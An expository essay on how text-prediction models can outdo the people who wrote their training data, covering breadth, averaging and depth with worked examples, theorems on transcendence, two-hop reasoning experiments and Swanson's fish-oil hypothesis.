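# Three ways a text predictor can outdo the people who wrote its training text: breadth, averaging and depth

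## What text predictors are trained to do, and three ways they can beat an author

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train a neural network to predict a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Researchers call the result a base model; chatbots such as ChatGPT are base models that their developers have trained further. A base model can answer questions in more fields than any of the people who wrote its training text, and on some tasks it scores higher than the best of them. It may do so because it has knowledge from many people in different fields (breadth), because it cancels out mistakes that people make individually (averaging), or because it solves problems that none of them could solve (depth).

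An author here is whoever or whatever produced part of the training text. If someone posts a chess program's games online, the program counts as an author.

A text predictor works on tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long or shorter. At each position, it takes the preceding tokens as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training makes small changes to the network that lower the average penalty.

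Suppose the training text contains a hundred sentences that begin "The capital of Switzerland is". Eighty continue correctly with "Bern" and twenty wrongly with "Zurich". A model that gives Bern a probability of 0.8 and Zurich 0.2 has a loss of 0.22 on each of the eighty (minus the natural logarithm of 0.8) and 1.61 on each of the twenty, for an average of 0.50. A model that gives Bern 0.95 and Zurich 0.05 has a loss of only 0.05 on each correct sentence but 3.00 on each mistaken one, for an average of 0.64. The second model does worse at prediction even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. If the preceding text gives no other clue to which city comes next, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, errors included.

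A program generates text by drawing tokens from these probabilities after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the model above answers "Zurich" one time in five. At 0.5, the share of "Bern" rises from 80% to 94%, and close to zero the answer is "Bern" every time. So a model that has accurately learned a 20% error rate can still answer without error, without further training.

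### Predicting text and doing the task

Loss measures how well a model predicts writing about geography, which differs from how well it would do in a geography exam. People easily confuse the two because the distinction hardly arises for a person who knows the answer.

The clearest demonstration used models that are very small by today's standards. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people do the task that models are trained on. Each person went through a random passage from the web, guessing each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every person. Practice did not seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly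 five hours, and ended between 26% and 32%.

Guessing the single most likely token is only part of what a model learns, so the researchers also tried to estimate human perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the predictor is choosing between. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, and gave odds on which was real. The researchers used these odds to estimate the probability people would have given the true token. Humans did worse than the smallest GPT-2. This result is less certain than the first because people are bad at giving calibrated odds, the interface offered only eleven settings, and some participants found the scoring hard to follow.

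None of this made GPT-2 a better writer than the participants. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all the plausible ones and use every clue that bears on them, including clues that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict tokens better than people and still plan badly, and that some of its lead may come from breadth, because it stores more general knowledge than a person does. There is a hint of this breadth in the original data. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, and one explanation they offer is that this filter removes many rare proper nouns.

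A model can also get better at a task without getting better at prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities on the company's main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent OpenAI models. Pachocki regards this fall as the main source of new abilities. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the same graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, though they are almost three years apart. He attributed OpenAI's progress in between almost entirely to later training and to models that reason before they answer. In a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that letting a model write out its reasoning drastically raises its abilities without improving its perplexity. So to find out whether a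 model has beaten an author, one has to score both on the task.

### The argument for a human ceiling

Many people think that a model trained on human writing cannot exceed human level, and their argument is reasonable. Training rewards the model only for matching text that people wrote. A perfect simulation of the writers would match that text as well as anything could, and it would have only the writers' abilities. Training therefore does not push the model towards abilities the writers lacked.

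The online essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* illustrates the argument with an example, though it goes on to reject the argument. Some theorems are too hard for people to prove, so their proofs do not appear on the internet, and a model of the internet therefore does not need to be able to prove them. Specialists in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by copying demonstrations, have a similar worry. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling", because a learner with no reward of its own has no way to correct the expert's mistakes. Their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), states that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform its expert,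 though it lists methods that add another mechanism to make this possible.

The argument goes wrong in two places. One is where it moves from "the writers" to "a writer". A simulation of a million people has the abilities of all of them, and the argument gives no reason to limit it to the abilities of one. Breadth and averaging are therefore both ways a model can outdo a single writer, even if everything it knows came from people.

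The other weak step is the claim that simulating the writers would predict the text as well as anything could. People write down things they did not work out, such as measurements or a chess engine's moves, and a model that could work them out would predict the text better than one that only simulated the writer. Depth requires either text of this kind or some way for the model to extend what it has learned beyond what the writers could do. Whether models gain depth in either way in practice is a much harder question.

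With that in place the routes can have exact definitions.

- **Breadth** is beating each author by holding knowledge that is spread over many authors in different fields. A librarian with a good encyclopaedia can answer a question about beetles and then one about maritime law, which neither the entomologist nor the lawyer who wrote the entries could do.
- **Averaging** is beating each author by cancelling mistakes that differ from author to author. Over a long run of sweet jars, the average of a hundred people's guesses will usually beat every one of the hundred.
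- **Depth** is solving a problem that no human author could solve, even with the authors' knowledge pooled and their separate mistakes removed. A student does this when she proves a theorem that had defeated all her teachers working together.

Averaging removes only the mistakes on which people differ. It preserves shared errors, which are mistakes that many authors make in the same way. If eighty of the hundred sentences had contained "Zurich", a low temperature would have produced "Zurich" every time.

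### Better than the best author

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the event of beating every author a name and a definition. Treat each author i as a function fᵢ that takes a question x and gives a probability to each possible answer y. A reward r(x, y) says how good the answer is. The score of an author, R(fᵢ), is the reward that the author earns on average, over questions from some test and over the answers the author might give. Write f̂ for the trained model, scored in the same way. The model achieves transcendence when

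R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

that is, when its expected reward is above that of the best single author.

The ceiling argument is right in one case, when every author is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model with the lowest loss is then the plain average of all the authors, so its score is the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best author's. Such a model never transcends when it samples at a temperature of 1, and can do so only at a lower temperature.

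Transcendence is a weak standard for superhuman ability, though, because the maximum in the formula is the score of a single author on the entire test. Suppose an exam has a hundred questions in each of three subjects, and three specialists each get everything right in their own subject and 10% right in the other two. Each scores 40%. A model that repeats the chemist on chemistry, the lawyer on law and the historian on history scores 100%. It transcends its authors by 60 percentage points, although it gives only answers that at least one of them already knew. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that the removal of errors in their own experiments, which concern averaging, is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

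### Three baselines

A more informative test compares the model with the best single author, a vote of many authors, and a panel of specialists who work together. The first comparison shows whether the model outperforms every individual author, and the other two show where any advantage comes from.

Say the model scores 90% on some exam and the best author 70%. If a majority vote of the authors also gets 90%, averaging explains the lead. The vote might instead get 72%, because most voters know little about most of the questions. If a panel with a specialist in each subject then gets 90%, breadth explains the rest of the lead. If the panel gets only 75%, even though its members together have all the relevant knowledge and check one another's work, the remaining 15 points may come from depth.

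The three opponents have no fixed order of strength. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, one of the few essays to treat the subject directly, Cunningham (2023) notes that the best human may do better or worse than the average of everyone's answers. On a question about tensor calculus, one mathematician is more reliable than the vote of a thousand passers-by. A model can therefore beat the vote using only what a few well-informed authors wrote, so a win over the vote shows little until the model is also compared with the panel.

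The comparison also needs an answer key that does not come from people's opinions. Cunningham observes that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth. If the key is the majority vote of human labellers, that vote is correct by definition, and a model can at best tie with it. Some tasks may have no other standard, since a sentence means more or less what readers take it to mean.

The main problem with comparing a program to the panel is that the program may win through speed and patience. A panel has an afternoon, or a month, and its members get tired. A program can try ten thousand variations on an argument overnight and check each with the same care. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* allows that recent mathematical successes may come from applying human techniques "more consistently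 or more tenaciously or faster", and counts this as a legitimate way for a student to surpass a master. In practice it is, but it differs from finding something the panel could not have found. One way to tell the two apart is to give the panel more time. If the gap narrows steadily, it was at least partly a gap in speed. But few panels will sit long enough to settle the matter, and a panel may also lack a member the problem requires. A lead over the panel therefore makes a result only a candidate for depth.

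### How earlier divisions fit

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates. Two of them correspond directly to averaging and breadth. "Noise" is averaging, and "specialization" is breadth. Specialization works because people tend to write about what they know, so the typical answer to a question about fish comes from someone who studies fish.

The third, "interpolation", at first looks like depth. The essay illustrates it with three unknown numbers, a, b and c. One person observes that a + b + c = 8 and a − b + c = 4, and can deduce that b = 2. A second person observes the same first sum and that a + b − c = 6, and can deduce that c = 1. Neither can work out a − b − c, but a model trained on both sets of observations can, because 8 − 2b − 2c = 2. The two people could also work it out within a minute if they pooled their observations, so the model's advantage comes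 from breadth and disappears against a panel. A combination would count towards depth only if specialists who had all the pieces still failed to make it.

"Priors", the fourth mechanism, is a true case of depth. A prior here is a built-in tendency to find some patterns more natural than others, and a model's priors may differ from a person's. Cunningham imagines records of the night sky that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. A model trained to predict new entries might pick up the cycle, but its answers would reflect it only under the right prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer of the time would, because that is how such questions are answered in its training text. But if given the start of a logbook entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position. The example is hypothetical, and in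 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model that beat people in this way.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive paragraph or an attractive picture without being able to produce one. A model that has learned their judgements can be used to search huge numbers of candidates for the best one. This is a borderline case because the search is an addition to text prediction, and much of the advantage comes from evaluating more candidates than people have the patience to read. A panel with endless patience could in principle read them all and pick the same winner.

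The essay also defines grades of "superhuman". The lowest requires a model to beat the average person's score, and the highest, "super-strong", requires it to beat whichever human did best on each separate question. The super-strong standard is similar to the panel, but more lenient because the humans aren't allowed to combine what they know, and harsher because it picks the best human after the fact. Picking afterwards credits lucky guesses, since on a multiple-choice exam with enough entrants, someone will get each question right.

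Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, divide transcendence into three modes according to what the training data must look like. In "skill denoising", all the authors write about the same things and make independent mistakes. In "skill selection", the authors know different things and write more about what they know. In "skill generalization", the test question is new to every author, and the model has to join pieces of knowledge from several of them. They compare the three modes to taking a vote, sending each question to the right specialist, and having specialists reason through a problem together. The third mode therefore belongs under breadth, like Cunningham's interpolation. Their experiments with artificial facts give some support for placing it there. They note that once the model writes down the fact that links two specialists' knowledge, a generalization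 problem becomes a selection problem.

| Route | Cunningham | Abreu and colleagues | Baseline that removes the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | Noise | Skill denoising | Vote of many authors |
| Breadth | Specialization, interpolation | Skill selection, skill generalization | Panel of specialists |
| Depth | Priors; tacit knowledge in part | Outside the taxonomy | None of the three |

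Abreu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the last row. They write that their framework "does not capture the idea of *skill discovery*", and they leave it to later work.

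## Knowing more fields than any one author

A text predictor can lower its loss by inferring from the preceding text what kind of person wrote a passage, since the passage has no author label. A passage that mentions estoppel and cites a court judgment probably comes from a lawyer, and will probably continue as a lawyer would write it. Given a passage about key lengths and elliptic curves, the same network predicts what a cryptographer would write. Its answer to a legal question resembles a lawyer's for the same reason.

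Abreu and colleagues write this as a weighted average. Let g(i | x) be the probability that a piece of training text containing question x comes from author i, and fᵢ(y | x) the probability that author i answers y. The predictor with the lowest loss gives each answer the probability

f̄(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) fᵢ(y | x).

The weights g add up to one and can differ from question to question. If they are equal for every question, the formula gives the plain average of the authors, which cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1. Breadth comes from shifting the weights towards the right author for each question.

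A text predictor's answer depends on a question's wording as well as its topic. Suppose lawyers and tenants write equal amounts about tenancy disputes, but lawyers use a certain technical term four times as often. By Bayes' rule, a question that contains the term comes from a lawyer four times out of five, so the weight on lawyers' answers rises from 50% to 80%. Cunningham quotes the blogger ryxcommar on this effect, who says that a more intelligent question to ChatGPT gets a more intelligent answer, much as a question in Spanish gets an answer in Spanish.

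However, the weights depend only on who writes about a question, not on who is right. This weighting works well in Cunningham's example of a set of medical scans, where a paediatric radiologist labelled the children and a veterinary radiologist labelled the animals. A model trained on both radiologists' labels could beat either of them over the whole set. The weighting works badly for subjects such as astrology and conspiracy theories, where the people who write most are often the least accurate. GPT-4, for example, listed the characteristics of Virgos when Cunningham asked for them in October 2023. His formal model suggests an even worse case, in which two people write down answers to every possible question, including guesses. He conjectures that a language model trained on their answers would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person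 had studied.

### The condition for two authors

Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that any two authors, a and b, must meet if the model is to beat both. Write rₓ(fₐ) for the average reward that author a earns on question x, and take the average E over the questions in the test. The condition is

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

The left bracket is how much better a is than b at question x. The right bracket is how much more likely a is than b to have written about it. Their product is positive when the better author is also more likely to have written about the question, and negative when the worse author is. The positive products have to outweigh the negative ones over the whole test.

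The model answers as a with probability g(a | x) and as b the rest of the time. Its score can differ from a's only when it answers as b, so its average lead over a is E[g(b | x)(rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(fₐ))]. The model beats a only if this is positive. Likewise, it beats b only if E[g(a | x)(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b))] is positive. Adding the two inequalities proves the condition.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer take a test that is half law and half cryptography. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each scores 60% overall. If each wrote 80% of the training text on their own field and 20% on the other's, the model sampled at a temperature of 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both fields, 18 points above either author's overall score. If they each wrote half the text on each field, the model would score 60%, the same as each author.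 If each wrote only 20% of the text on their own field, it would score 42%, below both.

Lowering the temperature makes the result depend much more sharply on who wrote most of the text. Suppose each author always gives the same answer to a given question. Near a temperature of zero, the model gives whichever answer is most common in the training text, so it matches the specialist's 90% if specialists wrote more than half of the text and drops to 30% if they wrote less.

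| Specialist's share of the text in their field | Left side of the condition | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy near temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% | 30% |

With more than two authors, a minority of specialists can still prevail if the non-specialists disagree with one another, but that is an effect of averaging.

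The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields, the cryptographer is right 30% of the time in both, and the lawyer writes 80% of everything, the left side is still 0.36. But the model scores 78% at a temperature of 1, below the lawyer's 90%. The condition misses this case because the proof adds two expressions, one of which is negative here. For the model to beat both authors by breadth, each author has to be better than the other in one of the fields.

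### A test with invented facts

With real text, researchers can rarely tell what each author knew. Abreu and colleagues therefore built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by about 54,500 facts such as who died where. They copied its structure from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model invent the names, so no model could have learned the answers from earlier training.

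They then grouped related facts into 5,000 clusters and created simulated authors. Each author knew 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another, and knew some clusters better than others. A parameter α set how closely authors kept to their expertise. An author who was right about a share s of the facts in a cluster wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α). An author who knows nothing about a cluster therefore never writes about it at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 writes down a fifth of its facts and gets them all wrong.

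The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs of this text, for values of α from 0.8 to 1. With enough authors, the model answered questions about single facts with near-perfect accuracy, even when each author knew only 1% of the world. Accuracy rose as authors kept more closely to what they knew.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. An author who knew 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing else would, at α = 0.8, still write roughly twenty false facts for every true one. A model can learn the truth from such text if the true version of a fact recurs while the false versions vary. Abreu and colleagues present the experiment as a case where non-experts share misconceptions, but the procedure they describe corrupts each author's facts separately, by swapping in another entity of the same type. Averaging therefore probably contributed to the result. The formula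 also has no setting that corresponds to astrology, because authors write equally about everything at α = 0 and never write more about what they know less.

### Two authors with half an answer each

So far, at least one author has known the answer to each question. Some questions are harder because no author could answer them alone. In Abreu and colleagues' fictional world, one author might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither could answer alone the question "Who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died?" Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Galadron Abyss, which links the two facts, the bridge.

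In this experiment, each author knew a single cluster. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-hop sentences in which both facts came from the same author's cluster, so that the model could learn the form of the question. Then they tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose two facts came from different authors' clusters.

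The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% of the spanning questions right. A program that ignores the first half of the question and names the most common entity of the right type would get about 20%. More two-hop examples helped steadily, but the authors' own fields contain a limited number of them. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. When the researchers let the model write down the bridge before answering, it got over 60%.

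Writing the bridge helps because it splits the question into two that somebody has already answered. The first author can answer "Where did Glimmerhold die?", and the model completes it as that author would. Once the words "Galadron Abyss" are in the preceding text, the model can continue as the second author would. At each step the model only has to write what the right specialist would write, so the problem is again one of skill selection.

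Without the written step, the network has to find the bridge and use it within a single pass. Abreu and colleagues suggest why it might learn to do this. Memorising two-hop answers requires one stored entry per answer, while combining facts requires one entry per single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the combining itself. If training favours simpler solutions, it should prefer combining once there are enough two-hop examples. But their experiment had 80,000 such examples and only about 54,500 facts in total. Unless the fixed amount is very large, combining was already the simpler solution, and accuracy still stopped at 34%.

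Later experiments suggest that a model's ability to combine facts silently depends heavily on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes how models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning but could succeed when one of the two was real. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled 97% of single facts but answered almost no two-hop questions. Adding two-hop sentences about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 78%, but left it at 1 or 2% for everyone else. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact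 Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same with a standard network trained to predict every token. An architecture they designed to combine facts could learn the skill when trained on answers alone, but under ordinary next-token training its accuracy rose and then declined.

One explanation is that the network stores the facts in a form that the next step cannot use. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that models of seven or eight billion parameters combined facts from their original training about half the time, but newly taught facts only about 30% of the time. Shi then replaced the network's internal state at the bridge with the state it has when it reads the bridge's name in an ordinary sentence. In one model, this raised accuracy on the new facts from between 21% and 28% to about 54%, because the second step already worked but had been receiving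 the wrong input.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether facts are in the prompt or only in a model's memory. It tested three open models, with written reasoning switched off, on questions that required combining two facts. When the prompt contained both facts, under invented names and among sixteen misleading chains, every model scored 100%. When the facts were only in memory, accuracy was between 37% and 64%, although the models could answer each half correctly on its own. For questions needing four facts, it was at most 12%. A model that has learned facts from two fields evidently can't always combine them without written reasoning.

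The largest commercial models do better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in January 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly with no written reasoning. Subramani ran a less systematic test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. To answer one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all twenty attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five steps and Sol two or three, and suspects that Astra benefits from passing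 information through the same layers more than once.

These limits matter more for connections that nobody has asked about, because nothing prompts the model to write out the steps that link the ideas. When someone has asked a question, the model can usually write out its steps.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known human example of such a connection is from medicine. In Raynaud's disease, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. By the mid-1980s, doctors had reported that patients often had abnormally viscous blood, and diet researchers had found that an acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

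*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes Swanson as a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician. He worked from the published literature, starting with article titles, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. Their citations did not reveal the connection. He called this kind of information "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning that each piece has been published but no publication has put them together.

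The hypothesis held up reasonably well. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial on 32 Raynaud's patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the onset of attacks. The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but it was not the only success. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, list six further examples, including a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine for which more than a dozen groups later reported supporting evidence.

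There is a good argument for calling this depth rather than breadth. Nobody had published the answer, and as far as the record shows, nobody had thought of it. A hundred specialists answering separately would all have missed it. A model that produced it would be superhuman by Cunningham's "super-strong" standard, because it would have beaten the best human on that question.

Choosing which facts to combine was also difficult. Swanson and Smalheiser point out that the number of possible combinations of literatures grows much faster than the literatures themselves. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a 2004 text-mining study, ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms each shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th, and in the ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. Swanson had not worked down a list like this,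 but a program with no hint of where to look would have to deal with a similar one.

The argument for breadth is that the conclusion is easy to draw once someone has both facts. Medicine lacked contact between the two groups of researchers who knew them. If a Raynaud's specialist and a fish-oil researcher discussed what might help the patients, one would mention that the patients' blood is too thick, the other would say that fish oil thins it, and they would probably reach the hypothesis quickly.

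The second of these two arguments is better, but not because the answer already followed from published facts. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, a 1989 analysis of Swanson's idea, counts "an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises" as one form of undiscovered public knowledge. Every unproved theorem fits that description, since it follows from axioms that anyone can look up. If following from public premises were enough to count as breadth, all of mathematics would count, including the theorems that AI systems have recently proved.

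An answer that combines several authors' knowledge counts as breadth if a panel of those authors would find it by talking to each other, and is otherwise a candidate for depth. This is a better test than whether the answer follows from what they know. By this test, the fish-oil hypothesis is breadth. So is another of Cunningham's examples, translation between two languages that no single person speaks, because two interpreters who share a third language can do it in relay.

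The panel has to be given a question. Without one, ten thousand specialists in different subjects would have about fifty million pairs of subjects to discuss, and a program that got through them first would have outdone the panel by searching exhaustively. A panel might also hear a link and wrongly dismiss it. If all the Raynaud's specialists had believed that thick blood was a harmless side effect of the disease, they might have rejected fish oil however long they talked. A model that proposed it for good reasons would have avoided their shared error, and its proposal would be a candidate for depth even though the inference has only two steps.

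### Connections that nobody asked for

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked why models that hold so much of the published literature don't produce many links like Swanson's. In the version in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he points out that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice when two facts about symptoms together suggested a cure. The blogger who posted the question had once joked that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but was less sure by February 2025.

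One partial answer, from the experiments on silent combination, is that a model may hold both facts in its weights and still fail to combine them until one appears in the text. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, responded to Patel with an essay proposing that models "daydream", or use computation to look for connections that no user has requested. This would be expensive, and the essay presents it mainly as a way to produce training data for later, cheaper models.

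In January 2026, Slashdot relayed an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team. According to that account, language models excelled at finding forgotten solutions and connections across fields, but Weil did not think they could make novel discoveries yet. The Berkeley statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy said that they seemed mainly to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly.

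Patel's complaint that models had discovered nothing is now out of date. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds that language models have made novel discoveries in many domains, often from prompts that contained no obvious expertise. For example, engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked a model to find a serious software vulnerability overnight and had a working attack in the morning. METR cautions that expertise may still have entered through the choice of problem, the training, or the checking of results.

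In each case METR quotes, though, a person had chosen the target, which is closer to asking a panel what might help Raynaud's patients than to noticing, unasked, that fish oil might. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also specifies the targets. It tests whether models can predict particular scientific results that appeared after their training data ended. Models recovered more of these results when a larger share of the facts in their training data occurred only once, and the benefit carried over to another scientific domain when the researchers added data from that domain.

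It is also unclear how much of the recent success comes from text prediction. METR suggests that the change since 2025 may be partly due to a shift from training on human writing to training directly against real-world results. Training against results can reward a model for a useful connection that no author wrote down.

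## Averaging away the mistakes of individual authors

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. It assumes that a group votes between two answers, one of them correct, and that each member has the same probability of being right and makes mistakes independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, a bigger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time.

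To prove this, suppose two people join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if all but one of the existing votes cancel out and both newcomers vote against the remaining one. If p is 60%, the chance that the remaining vote is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The chance that the remaining vote is right and both newcomers are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. So the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. If p is below one half, the reverse is true. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 25% of the time.

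When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. In a large group, it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

### The vote inside a predictor

Training pushes a text predictor's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, so the probability it gives each answer is close to the share of authors who gave that answer. If 600 of 1,000 authors answered a question correctly, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.6.

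Averaging can work even when the authors answer different questions. Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which the task was to sort random points into ten classes. Five simulated authors each used a slightly wrong version of the true sorting rule, and each of 10,000 points got a label from just one of them, chosen at random. A simple model trained on these labels beat the best author at low temperatures, provided the authors' rules differed enough. The model had to fit one rule to all the labels, so the authors' separate errors partly cancelled.

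### Why a temperature of 1 gives an average author

A model can learn how often authors give each answer without choosing the most common one. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues shows that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best author in its training data if every author is equally likely to have answered each question. The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities.

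1. The model's expected loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, which the model cannot change. The other is zero if the model's probabilities match those of the text and positive if they don't. The best model therefore matches the average of its k authors, f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).
2. To find the model's expected reward on a question, multiply the probability of each answer by its reward and add up the results. Since the probabilities are averages over the authors, the expected reward is too: rₓ(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ rₓ(fᵢ).
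3. Averaging over all the questions in the test gives R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ), and an average cannot exceed its largest term, maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

A model sampled at a temperature of 1 in effect gives the answer of one author picked at random. If three authors score 50%, 60% and 85%, the model scores 65%, whether or not their mistakes overlap.

### Counting the votes

Suppose authors give the right answer to some question 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 60% of the time. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. These add up to 0.40, so after rescaling the model is right 90% of the time.

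The right answer starts out six times as likely as each wrong one. At a temperature of 0.5 it is 36 times as likely, and at 0.25 it is 1,296 times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

Theorem 2 states the general rule. Imagine a model that always gives its most probable answer. If it would beat the best author, then the ordinary model also beats the best author at every temperature below some threshold. The converse holds too. The proof relies on the limit in the example: lowering the temperature brings the model's score as close as we like to the score of its most probable answers, so if that score is above the best author's, the model's own score eventually is too. (The formula in the paper applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, where programs normally use their logarithms. This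 changes the results at intermediate temperatures but not the limit near zero.)

The theorem does not guarantee that the most probable answers are good. That depends on how the authors' mistakes are distributed. The most probable answer can be right even when each author is wrong most of the time, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with two authors. Suppose both give the right answer 45% of the time, and that the first otherwise gives wrong answer A and the second wrong answer B. On average, the right answer has a probability of 45% and each wrong answer 27.5%. Near a temperature of zero, a model trained on both authors is always right, while a model trained on either one alone would always be wrong.

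### One careless author

A model can even outdo its only author by averaging. In Theorem 3, the author knows every answer but picks an option at random with probability ρ. With five options and ρ = 0.5, the author is right 50% of the time through knowledge and another 10% by luck, and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. These are the same probabilities as in the example above, so a model trained on this author alone can also reach 100% accuracy.

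This works for any ρ below 1. An author who picks at random nine times in ten is right 28% of the time and gives each wrong answer 18% of the time, so the right answer is still the most common. But the mistakes have to be random. An author who believes that Zurich is the capital of Switzerland will write "Zurich" every time, and a model trained only on that author has no correct answers to recover.

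Ten authors can produce the same 28% if one of them knows the answer and the other nine guess. The paper's fourth theorem covers this case, in which each author knows one subject perfectly and guesses at random in all the others. A model trained on all their writing can answer everything correctly at a low temperature. This combines breadth and averaging, because the specialist supplies the answer and the other authors' guesses cancel out.

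### A hundred authors who are mostly wrong

Abreu and colleagues tested averaging in their world of invented facts. Each simulated author knew a random 20% of the facts, had a false version of the other 80%, and wrote equally about everything. The researchers trained GPT-2 on ten million samples. With 100 authors, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the authors, as Theorem 1 predicts.

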